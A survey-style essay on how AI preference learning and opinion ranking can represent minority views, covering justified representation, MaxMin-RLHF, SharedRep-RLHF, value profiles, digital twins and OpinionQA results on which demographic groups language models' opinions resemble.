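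Justified representation can still leave a group just below its size threshold unrepresented. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2022) describes an election for three places in which 66 voters approve candidates a, b and c, 33 approve d, and one approves e. Electing a, b and c ignores 34 of the 100 voters, but justified representation permits it because the threshold is 100/3, slightly more than 33. The Droop quota would lower the threshold to 26 and give d's supporters a claim. Aziz and colleagues note that their proofs work with either quota.

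In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) used justified representation to choose which online comments to highlight. Their data came from two sessions about campus protests, each with about 300 participants, held on the consultation platform Remesh. For each of ten questions, they selected eight comments using three methods, each with and without the justified representation requirement. They counted a participant as unrepresented if she agreed with none of the eight.

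| How comments were ranked | Unrepresented without the requirement | Unrepresented with it | Ratio of total scores, without to with |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| By lowest approval rate among left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| By an automated classifier for qualities such as respect and reasoning | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

The requirement lowered the total score only slightly, as the last column shows. In theory the loss can be far larger. With eight places, the requirement could cut the total score to an eighth under the second ranking, and by any factor under a classifier that ignores approvals. But if opinions fall into a few cohesive groups, a few places are enough to meet the requirement, and the rest can go to the highest-scoring comments. In the Remesh data, no question needed more than two comments to meet it.

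Revel and colleagues give two practical arguments for this approach. A platform doesn't have to infer anyone's demographic attributes, which may violate privacy or be illegal, and the groups change with the subject, since a city budget and a basketball game divide people differently. The requirement also improved representation for left-, centre- and right-leaning participants, though these groups are themselves defined by views. The evidence is weaker because participants voted on only a small share of the comments. Remesh's software predicted their other votes, so some of the people counted as represented were only predicted to agree.

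### Learning groups from preferences

Justified representation considers every possible set of people who approve the same thing. Preference learning needs a manageable number of reward models, so researchers usually sort labellers into a few clusters first. Other methods also avoid using demographic attributes. Value profiles are written summaries of what a person cares about. Polis is a platform that groups participants by their votes, and Anthropic used it to gather public input for its Collective Constitutional AI project.

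MaxMin-RLHF, the 2024 method from Chakraborty and colleagues, finds clusters with a standard statistical procedure called expectation–maximisation.

1. The developer chooses the number of clusters and starts with a different reward model for each.
2. The procedure assigns each person to the reward model that gives the highest probability to the choices she made.
3. It refits each reward model to the choices of the people now assigned to it.
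4. It repeats the second and third steps until the assignments settle.

If one of two initial reward models leans slightly towards X, the procedure will tend to assign people who chose X to that model, and refitting will make it lean further. In a test with 60 simulated users split evenly between two clusters, the procedure assigned everyone correctly after four rounds.

The method then trains a single language model for all the clusters. At each step it finds the cluster with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the model to raise it, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. This follows the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does. In the film-review experiment, where ordinary training had ignored the 20% who wanted brevity, the reviews became both positive and short. In a larger experiment, GPT-4 used each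 group's preferences to judge the trained models' answers against the starting model's. When one group had ten times as many users as the other, training with a single reward model gave win rates of 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. MaxMin-RLHF raised these to 57.5% and 60.0%.

Chakraborty and colleagues justify their groups mainly on demographic grounds, but in their appendix they also attribute disagreement to expertise, carelessness and ambiguous wording. So by their own account, a cluster may not correspond to any social group.

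Helping the worst-off cluster can also go far beyond proportional representation. Suppose the holders of X get a reward of 1 when the model answers X and 0 when it answers Y, and the reverse for the holders of Y. Ignoring the penalty, the lower of the two average rewards is highest when the model gives each answer half the time. Cluster size makes no difference, so the 50 holders of Z would also get half the responses, even though 950 people disagree with them. The result is less extreme when one answer can please both sides, as a short, positive review does.

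Identifying the worst-off cluster is also difficult, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to all of one cluster's scores would leave its predicted choices unchanged but could make it look better off.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) keep the separate reward models but omit the second stage. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, one preferring concise answers, one detailed and one technical, and collected 971 comparisons. Their method sorts raters into three clusters by the average content and length of the answers each rater preferred, then fits a simple reward model to each cluster's comparisons.

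A single reward model correctly predicted 46.9% of choices by raters held back for testing, and the separate models correctly predicted 67.9%. For the two groups labelled minorities, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 68.8% and from 40.3% to 73.1%, while for the one labelled the majority it rose from 56.2% to 63.5%. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed from 15.9 to 9.6 points, but the supposed majority became the worst served.

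These results are weak evidence that the method protects minorities. All three groups had the same number of raters, so none was a majority of the raters. The single model did worse than random guessing between two answers, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. Gopinadh and colleagues stopped at the reward models and did not train a language model on them, so any benefit to users is still hypothetical.

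Their clusters overlapped heavily, scoring 0.199 on a scale where 1 means complete separation. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute this to the groups differing "stylistically, not semantically". This is a serious limitation for protecting minority views. Someone who believes X and someone who believes Y would belong in the same cluster if both like short answers, and a model could satisfy the whole cluster with concise arguments for Y. The same applies to the users who wanted shorter film reviews. The procedures could in principle separate people by opinion if the comparisons concerned contested questions, but these experiments mostly tested preferences about how answers are written.

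### Clusters with little data

Separate reward models also leave less data for each model. If all 1,000 people contribute the same number of comparisons, a model for the 50 holders of Z has a twentieth of the data. Estimation error usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so this model's error would be about 4.5 times that of a model fitted to everyone's comparisons. A developer could recruit more holders of Z, but would have to question about 2,000 people to find 100 of them.

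In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) confirmed that the problem affects MaxMin-RLHF. In a version of the film-review experiment, the minority needed to be about 20% of the population before its results came close to the majority's. Their solution relies on groups sharing some preferences. One part of the reward model learns a small set of traits from everyone's comparisons, and each group gets its own weights for those traits. A small group's data only has to determine a few weights instead of a whole reward model.

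They tested this on film reviews, school mathematics problems and single-turn dialogue. For film reviews, the simulated majority wanted brevity and the simulated minority mainly wanted positive sentiment, with some weight on brevity. For mathematics, both simulated groups put some weight on correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted short solutions and the minority step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average satisfaction score on the first two tasks (higher is better). Max-min training with perfect knowledge of what each group wanted reached 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

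| Minority's share | Film reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Pooling helped most when the minority was very small. In mathematics, separate models did better once the minority reached 15%, presumably because the minority then had enough data of its own and gained less from the majority's. But MaxMin-RLHF scored lower in mathematics with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, so something besides the amount of data must have affected the scores.

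The reply therefore works for groups whose preferences overlap with the majority's, as those of the minorities in the film-review and mathematics tasks did by design. Other people's data could help a model learn that the holders of Z like clear or correct answers, but it can't help on the question where they disagree with everyone else. Mukherjee and colleagues also assume that developers know each labeller's group. They suggest using MaxMin-RLHF's procedure to find the groups when this is unknown, but the successful test of that procedure used two clusters of equal size. A cluster with 1% of the people is likely to be much harder to find.

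### People who never took part

Clustering methods can only use the votes that people cast. Suppose a consultation attracts 500 of the 1,000 people, 480 from group B and 20 from group A. If the participants are typical of their groups, 157 of them hold X (13 from A and 144 from B). With ten places the threshold is 50, so X still has a claim to representation even though most of A stayed away. This is an advantage of counting views, because people who share an opinion can stand in for one another.

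That advantage disappears for a view held only within the group that is mostly absent. Suppose 120 members of A would approve a third option, W, that nobody in B would approve. If all 1,000 people voted, W's supporters would pass the threshold of 100, but only about 12 of them attend the consultation, where the threshold is 50. The answer can then satisfy justified representation without including W, and nobody could tell from the votes that a view is missing.

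Revel and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they ask whether a platform should count all its users or only those who saw a post. They leave the choice to each platform. Predicting the missing votes doesn't solve the problem, because a platform may know little more than the social attributes of someone who has never voted, and would then have to guess her views from those.

A better reply is to use attributes when inviting people but not when counting votes. If organisers made sure 100 of the 500 participants came from A, about 60 of them would support W, enough to give it a place. But this concedes part of the case for demographic groups, because the organisers need to know who is absent before they can trust the clusters.

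### Hateful views

Mill's lone dissenter could be a bigot. The definition of justified representation ignores a statement's content, so 100 people who approve the same racist statement, and no other, can claim one of the ten places. This is harder to prevent with approval ballots, which, as Lackner and Skowron explain, don't distinguish between a voter who is indifferent to a candidate and one who opposes it. A statement that 900 people find abhorrent therefore does as well as one they merely haven't endorsed. MaxMin-RLHF could give hateful views even more influence, since in the simplified calculation 50 people who hold one would get half the responses.

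Defenders can reply that they don't protect views for being rare. Under justified representation, a group has a claim to a place when enough people agree, and the holders of Z are too few to get any of the ten places. This answers the objection that every eccentric opinion would deserve a place, but it doesn't exclude hateful opinions, which can have many supporters.

A developer can exclude such opinions by limiting the list of candidates. A group is cohesive only if its members approve something in common on that list, so if the racist statement is removed and they approve nothing else on it in common, they lose their claim. The developer could apply standards of evidence and harm first, then divide the places among the remaining statements. Ranking by civility would not be enough, because Revel and colleagues' system uses the ranking only to choose among sets of comments that already satisfy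 every group's claim.

Whoever sets those standards has considerable power over dissent, and their mistakes may harm the people the standards are supposed to protect. Revel and colleagues cite research showing that civility classifiers disproportionately flag comments written in African-American English and comments that describe encounters with racism. A filter meant to remove hatred of a demographic minority could therefore also remove what members of that minority say about that hatred.

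Mill thought people should be free to publish the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but could be punished for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Under his argument, a hateful view should be free from suppression in most circumstances, but it has no right to a model's endorsement. A chatbot can explain who holds such a view and why when a user asks, and still leave it out of a list of reasonable answers.

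## How much group membership reveals about a person's opinions

A person's social group reveals something about her opinions, but usually very little. The average difference between two groups can still be large enough to matter. If group membership settled opinions, protecting demographic groups would also protect views, because a developer who recruited enough members of a group would collect that group's opinions along with them. If membership revealed nothing, balancing a panel by race or age would leave its mix of opinions to chance.

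### From a group's average to one of its members

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic warning against it in 1950, when he showed that American states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy, even though immigrants were more likely than other Americans to be illiterate. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where most people could read. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) applies the warning to people who label text. Even if White raters are on average more likely to call African-American English toxic, a particular White rater may not be.

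In the invented population, group A favours X, but anyone who infers that a given member of A holds X will be wrong about 70 of the 200. Splitting the variance of opinion shows how much the group does reveal. Score each person 1 for X and 0 for Y. The mean is 0.37, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.2331. Between-group variance is what would remain if every member held exactly her group's average opinion:

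0.2 × (0.65 − 0.37)² + 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.37)² = 0.0196

Within-group variance comes from differences among members of the same group:

0.2 × 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.2135

The 35-point gap between the groups, which would look like a deep divide in a poll, accounts for only about 8% of the variance in opinion. The other 92% lies within the groups. Knowing a person's group also improves guesses about their opinion only modestly. Guessing Y for everyone is right 63% of the time, and guessing X for members of A and Y for members of B raises that to 69%.

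Real data on raters give similar figures. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Hu and Collier ran regressions on several datasets of human judgments and found that attributes such as gender, age and education explained less than 10% of the variance in most subjective tasks, although the effect was statistically significant. When language models simulate people, their answers often depend more on such attributes than real people's answers do, which is called over-determination. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), political party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in simulated answers as in human ones.

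### Predicting an answer from other answers

Even a weak predictor is useful when nothing better is available, so researchers have compared how well people's attributes and their own earlier answers predict their opinions. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) made an early comparison in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, using the American polls in OpinionQA. They first compared pairs of respondents who shared all their recorded demographics, including region, sex, age, education, race, marital status and income. Agreement within these pairs was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.4 to 0.5, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Pairs agreed more about guns and family life than about race and the country's future.

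Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often people with different demographics agree. Many poll questions have one popular answer, so two Americans picked at random would also agree fairly often. In a more informative test, Hwang and colleagues sampled 100 people for each of 15 topics and asked text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, to predict their multiple-choice answers. They set aside a fifth of each person's answers as background, and for each new question picked the eight closest to it in meaning.

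| What the model knew about the person | Share of answers exactly right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Demographics and ideology | 0.47 |
| Eight past opinions | 0.52 |
| Demographics, ideology and eight past opinions | 0.54 |

Giving the model eight of a person's opinions raised its accuracy by nine points, while giving it the person's attributes raised it by four. Adding the attributes to the opinions raised accuracy by only two more points, and some of that gain came from party and ideology, which are partly opinions themselves. With the eight opinions and demographics but not ideology, accuracy was 0.53, within the margin of error of the result for opinions alone.

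The test favoured past opinions in one respect, because they came from the same topic as the question. For example, someone's view on illegal gun sales is a good guide to her view on gun safety courses. The model is also long out of date, so the accuracies are of historical interest. But other researchers have found the same ordering with newer models and a different kind of data.

### What a model learns from raters' attributes

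Hwang and colleagues only prompted a model that was already trained, and it may have made poor use of demographics because it had learned too little about how groups differ. Orlikowski and colleagues dealt with this by training models on raters' judgments. For their 2023 study, they took 111,780 ratings that 5,002 Americans had given to comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and reduced each rating to toxic or not toxic. They compared three versions of a model built on RoBERTa.

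1. The baseline had a separate final layer for each rater, which learned from that person's own ratings.
2. The group version added a layer that all members of a social group shared. Orlikowski and colleagues tried this with gender, age, education and sexual orientation in turn.
3. The control kept the group layers but shuffled people among the groups at random. If extra layers helped merely by making the model larger, the control would improve too.

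The group layers made no significant difference for any group. The three versions scored 62.23, 62.25 and 62.41 for women's ratings, and 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63 for men's, on a 100-point scale that gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that a person's own ratings already reflect whatever could be learned from her group, along with the effects of her attitudes, moral values and temperament.

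The model had already seen an average of about 22 judgments from each rater, so this result doesn't show that attributes are useless when a developer knows nothing else about a rater. The study also tested only one attribute at a time, and most of the comments were not about the groups in question. Orlikowski and colleagues would expect attributes to help more when the text concerns the raters' own group. The argument for letting targeted people judge insults concerns text of this kind.

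In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) closed two of these gaps by combining four attributes and testing models on people absent from the training data. They assembled five datasets containing 147,297 ratings from 2,614 Americans, who rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized language model, to predict individual ratings from the text alone, from the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, from the text with an arbitrary ID number for the rater, or from all of these together.

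When the model predicted how familiar raters would judge new texts, knowing their demographic attributes improved its predictions slightly on every task. Using a number to identify each rater improved them much more, and adding attributes to these numbers made no substantial difference. When the raters were also new, attributes gave almost no advantage over the text alone.

If the model had learned how, say, older women tend to judge politeness, that knowledge should have carried over to older women who were not in its training data. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was instead using attributes to identify individual raters. In the intimacy data, only one rater was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high-school education, so his attributes identified him. But 16 raters were White women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, so their attributes could not distinguish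 them from one another. When Orlikowski and colleagues analyzed the two kinds of rater separately, attributes helped substantially for people with unique combinations but gave no consistent benefit for people with common ones.

Another possible explanation they mention is that people with rare combinations of attributes have had more distinctive experiences, which shape their judgments more. The failure with new raters counts against this, but not conclusively, because a model can learn the effect of an attribute only by seeing many people who have it, however many texts each of them rates, and the intimacy model trained on just 182 people. Fleisig and colleagues also found conflicting evidence in other data, where raters judged texts that might insult particular groups. Attributes improved predictions there, while predictions using identity numbers were less accurate than those using the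 text alone.

### Describing a person by her values

An identity number is useless for anyone outside the training data and gives no information about the people in it. Value profiles are meant to avoid both problems. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) produce and test them in four steps.

1. They divide each person's ratings at random into some for writing the profile and some for testing it.
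2. One language model, the encoder, reads the first set and writes a short description of values that would explain those ratings, such as a high tolerance for offensive language.
3. A second model, the decoder, reads the profile and a new text, and estimates the probability of each rating the person might give. Training adjusts the decoder on half of the people and leaves the encoder as it is.
4. They test the system on the other half, whose profiles the encoder writes from their own ratings.

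To measure what a description is worth, Sorensen and colleagues train one decoder with it and another with no information about the rater. Each decoder's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rating that the person actually chose, so confident mistakes cost the most. The usable information in the description is the difference:

usable information = average loss without the description − average loss with it

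In the invented population, a perfect decoder with no information about a person would have an average loss of 0.95 bits when predicting X or Y. Adding the person's group would lower the loss to 0.89 bits, a reduction of about 6%. A profile that showed clearly which view the person held would lower it to zero.

Sorensen and colleagues applied this measure to six datasets and put most weight on the four large ones. People's past ratings held the most usable information, and profiles kept more than 70% of it. Demographics generally added little, even when the decoder had all of them at once, and the gain was usually not statistically significant. The exception was OpinionQA, where demographics held at least as much information as profiles, mainly because they included political affiliation. The evidence about people comes from three of the large datasets, because the "raters" in the fourth,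 ValuePrism, are values, rights and duties in this experiment.

Sorensen and colleagues also used profiles to find opinion clusters. They drew 100 profiles at random and used the decoder to predict ratings from each. A search then picked the set of two, four or eight profiles that gave the lowest total loss when each person was assigned to the profile that fit them best. They compared these clusters with the single attribute that best predicted ratings in each dataset.

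In DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, two clusters predicted ratings better than the rater's country did. Four clusters predicted hate speech ratings better than religiosity did, and OpinionQA answers better than ideology did. The clusters did not outnumber the demographic groups in any of these comparisons.

The clusters differed in how closely they matched social groups. In OpinionQA, one consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals, a division that largely matches what pollsters already record. In DICES, the two-cluster split separated people who tolerated offensive language from people who were sensitive to potential harm. When Sorensen and colleagues used four clusters, each drew almost evenly from every demographic group. A developer who balanced the DICES panel perfectly by age, gender and race could still have too few of the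 sensitive raters and no way of noticing.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the method needs some of a person's ratings to place her in a cluster, while a form is enough to place her in a demographic group. Profiles are also guesses, since several sets of values could explain the same ratings and the encoder may pick the wrong one. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a person could read and correct her profile, and argue that people have more say over their values than over their country of birth. They still recommend collecting demographic data to check whether a system serves some groups worse than others.

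### Small effects that add up

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that attributes are more useful than these experiments suggest. It tested language models on three datasets of offensiveness ratings with many raters per text. Some models used prompts alone, and others received further training. The models predicted whether a given person would find a text offensive. They were given no attributes, the person's attributes, or the attributes and an instruction to reason first about how these might affect the person's reaction.

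Giving models a rater's attributes hardly improved their predictions of that person's ratings. With offensive and inoffensive ratings weighted equally, prompted models were right 58.7% of the time without the attributes and 58.9% with them, while trained models did slightly worse with them. Wang and colleagues then averaged the predictions for each text, within each social group and across all raters, and compared the averages with people's actual ratings. The table shows the squared error, so lower is better.

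| Models and level | No attributes | Attributes | Attributes and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, social groups | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Prompted, all raters | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| Trained, social groups | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Trained, all raters | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

In their explanation, a rating is the sum of a common reaction to the text, a shift associated with the rater's social groups, and a personal remainder that attributes can't predict. Averaging over n people divides the variance of the remainder by n but leaves the shift unchanged. Consider predicting the share of X among n people drawn at random from group A. The expected squared error is 0.2275/n + 0.0784 using the overall figure of 37%, and 0.2275/n using A's own figure of 65%. For one person, knowing the group cuts the error by about a quarter, from 0.306 to 0.228. For 50 people, it cuts the error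 by 95%, from 0.083 to 0.005. The reduction is 0.0784 in both cases, but for one person most of the error comes from the remainder.

The data are consistent with small shifts. No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same text. Two raters from the same group agreed with each other at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two raters from different groups. In the invented population that difference is about 14 points (58% against 44%), so groups A and B are further apart than most of the groups in these datasets.

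Part of the improvement in the table may come from variation in the model's answers rather than from what the profiles reveal about the groups. A model that sees only the text will tend to give the same yes or no for every rater, so its average is close to 0 or 1, far from the true share in a divided group. Giving it a different profile each time varies its answers, which moves the average away from the extremes and can lower the squared error even if the variation has nothing to do with how the groups differ. Wang and colleagues found that models with attributes but no reasoning step rarely estimated the shifts informatively, yet they reduced the group-level error about as much as models that reasoned. Shuffling the profiles among raters, as Orlikowski and colleagues did in 2023, would help to separate the two causes.

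The statistical argument holds whatever explains the table. It also shows that the share of variance is a poor measure of whether a small group differs from everyone else. With two groups, the between-group variance is w(1 − w) × gap², where w is the smaller group's share of the population. If A had only 20 of the 1,000 people, and support for X were still 65% in A and 30% among everyone else, the gap would still be 35 points, but group membership would explain about 1% of the variance instead of 8%. Ranking attributes by variance explained would therefore put those that define the smallest minorities near the bottom, however distinctive those minorities' views were.

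A developer learns little about what one user thinks from that user's race or age, but an auditor may find a real difference when using the same attributes to check whether a chatbot suits one group worse than another. The gaps that Ali and colleagues found between models trained on different groups' ratings are group-level differences of this kind.

### Learning from individuals instead

Some researchers conclude that models should learn about people individually. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on pooled judgments suits an "average user" who may not exist. A model that learned each user's preferences could serve people with minority tastes better without serving others worse. It would also protect opinion minorities without anyone having to decide which groups count.

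The proposal needs data about each person that bear on the question at hand. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the data are plentiful but general. A digital twin is a language model that uses information about a specific person to answer as that person would. Each twin drew on its participant's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, which took about two and a half hours to complete. The participants and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation.

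Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. The correlation shows how well the twins' answers predicted which people would answer higher or lower than others.

| What produced the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
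| Model with 14 attributes, including party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with all the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy compared with the 14 attributes alone, but they did raise the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can rise without accuracy improving. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while fuller twins might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, but only the fuller twins put the two people in the right order. Even so, the correlation was only 0.197, which corresponds to about 4% of the variance. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models and settings, and the best correlation was 0.232.

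These results look inconsistent with those of Hwang and of Orlikowski, where a person's own answers were by far the best predictor. The most likely reason is that those answers were more relevant to the opinions being predicted. Hwang and colleagues predicted opinions about guns from other opinions about guns, and Orlikowski and colleagues predicted politeness ratings from other politeness ratings. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects that the original questionnaire mostly hadn't covered. A chatbot often lacks relevant answers too, because users raise new subjects all the time and new users have no history.

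Models that learn from individuals can also be less accurate for some people than for others. Peng's digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), accuracy was about equal across gender, age group and household stage, but errors were concentrated among people who gave rare patterns of answers. Checking accuracy only by those attributes would not have revealed that the system was least reliable for people with unusual opinions.

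Other decisions have to be the same for everyone, however much a developer knows about each user. A platform either removes a comment or leaves it up. A limit on dangerous instructions would be pointless if each user could set their own. Gârbacea proposes bounded personalisation, in which a model adapts to each user within safety limits that all users share. People who disagree about where those limits should be still have to share them, so there is again a single population with a majority and a minority.

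Even where personalisation is possible, it may do harm that no individual user notices. If a chatbot argued for X with the 370 people who hold it and for Y with the other 630, everyone might be satisfied, but nobody would hear the other side. Users would lose what Mill thought listeners gain from rare opinions. Gârbacea lists such filter bubbles among the risks, along with manipulation and locking in people's existing values.

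### Accurate about each person, wrong about the population

Wu and Bodhwani add that a system can predict individuals' views accurately without covering the population's range of views. For example, a model that never predicts Z, which 5% of the invented population hold, will still be right about the other 95%.

In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) built agents from the detailed survey answers of 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey and had each agent choose among several options in everyday scenarios. On average, the most popular option received 69% of the choices. When Özkan asked the same model to estimate the whole population's distribution directly, the top option received 36%. Both figures are model outputs, so comparing them doesn't show which was closer to the truth. A second test compared the agents' votes with the official result of a past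 national election. The largest party had won 42.6% of the vote, but the agents gave it 88.0%. The survey answers didn't cover the party identities and candidates that had decided many votes, so supporters of two ideologically distinct parties looked almost alike.

Even good predictions can produce this kind of pile-up. If a model picks the most likely answer for each person, and the same answer is most likely for most people, the total will overstate how common that answer is. Drawing each answer at random in proportion to its probability corrects this if the probabilities are reliable, as those from Sorensen and colleagues' decoders generally were, but it lowers accuracy about individuals. The best guesses from group membership alone are right for 69% of the 1,000 people, and they assign X to everyone in group A and no one in group B. Random draws with the correct probabilities would be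 right for only about 57%, but would give about 130 holders of X in A and 240 in B, matching the actual numbers. A developer who chose the method with higher individual accuracy would therefore leave out all 240 holders of X in group B.

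## How language models misstate the surveyed opinions of subgroups

A chatbot usually answers without knowing its user's age, race or past opinions, so everyone who asks it a question gets answers from the same distribution, which may resemble some groups' opinions more than others'. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) introduced OpinionQA to measure this resemblance, and several later studies reuse its questions or method.

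### From answer probabilities to a score

OpinionQA contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by Pew Research, an American polling organisation, on subjects from guns to privacy. Pew also recorded 12 attributes of each respondent, including region, age, income, religion and political party, which define 60 groups. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, trained only to predict text, and five had further training on human feedback.

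1. The model reads the question and its lettered options, with no hint about who is supposed to be answering.
2. The researchers record the probability that the model gives to each letter as the next piece of text.
3. They leave out the option of refusing to answer and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1. If A has a probability of 0.3 and B has 0.1, the model's opinion distribution is 75% A and 25% B.
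4. They compare this distribution with people's answers, either for all respondents or for one group.

The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability has to move, and how many places along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. With N ordered options the distance is at most N − 1, so

alignment score = average over all questions of [1 − distance / (N − 1)]

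and a score of 1 is a perfect match. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one place away and scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all" is three places away and scores 0. With only two options, the distance is simply the difference between the shares choosing one of them. On the invented population's question, a model that always answers Y scores 0.63 against everyone, 0.70 against group B and 0.35 against group A.

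### Which groups the 2023 models matched

Each of the 60 groups resembled the American public more closely than any of the nine models did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. The table gives the alignment scores of davinci, an OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, the latest feedback-trained OpenAI model in the study.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
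|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | −0.117 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 | −0.059 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 | −0.095 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 | −0.072 |
| Men | 0.790 | 0.697 | −0.093 |
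| Women | 0.787 | 0.701 | −0.086 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The ranking of groups did change in that direction, but text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table less closely than davinci did. Liberals and postgraduates rose in the ranking because their scores fell less than those of other groups.

Human feedback is a plausible cause, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. OpenAI developed text-davinci-003 from a different base model, and AI21's feedback-trained model matched much the same groups as the base models. Santurkar and colleagues note that the favoured groups resemble the labellers in OpenAI's published research, who were mostly young and college-educated and included almost nobody over 65. They caution that the labellers for OpenAI's commercial models are unknown.

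"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" lists people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and frequent worshippers among the groups that models represent poorly. For older people, this is clearest in the base models. In text-davinci-003, the gap between the oldest and youngest respondents almost disappeared because the scores for younger people, which measure how closely the model's opinions match theirs, fell further. That model matched very conservative people worst. Its widest gap between groups was 0.060, between liberals and very conservative people, who are defined by their opinions. Its scores for men and women differed by only 0.004, and those for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic respondents were within 0.009 of one another.

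Telling a model which group to answer for improved most scores slightly but did not remove the disparities.

### Two failures behind the same score

text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was over 99%, although real Democrats were not that unanimous. Santurkar and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had the wrong opinions altogether, or the most common opinions of some group without its dissenters.

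To find out, they sharpened each group's answers by raising the share of people choosing each option to a very high power and rescaling, which puts nearly all the weight on the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers came close to the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. Slocum and colleagues' formula describes preference learning as sharpening the shares of people who prefer each answer in much the same way.

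The ordinary score cannot distinguish a model that gives another group's opinions from one that exaggerates the right group's majority opinion. For example, if 65% of group A holds X, one model of A might give X 30% of the time, which is the correct share for group B, while another always gives X. Both are 35 points from A's share, so both score 0.65. Against A's sharpened distribution, in which everyone holds X, the first model scores 0.30 and the second scores 1.

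These errors also need different remedies. If a model has learned group B's opinions, its developer could recruit more members of A to label data. But if the model already gives A's modal view every time, more labellers from A would add more votes for X, and the 70 dissenters would be no better represented.

A model can also score well by spreading probability across the options. One that chose between X and Y by tossing a coin would score 0.85 for group A and 0.80 for group B without any information about either. The smallest base model, ada, had the best scores of all nine models for most groups, which suggests that some of the base models' advantage came from this spread rather than from information about public opinion.

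### Base models and trained models in 2026

A better test of training compares models that share the same base. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares three such pairs of open models on 59 of Pew's economic questions. Each model answered in its own words, as if in an interview, and another model sorted the replies into Pew's answer options. The researchers ran the test both without a description of the person and with six descriptions, such as "Democrat" or "Protestant".

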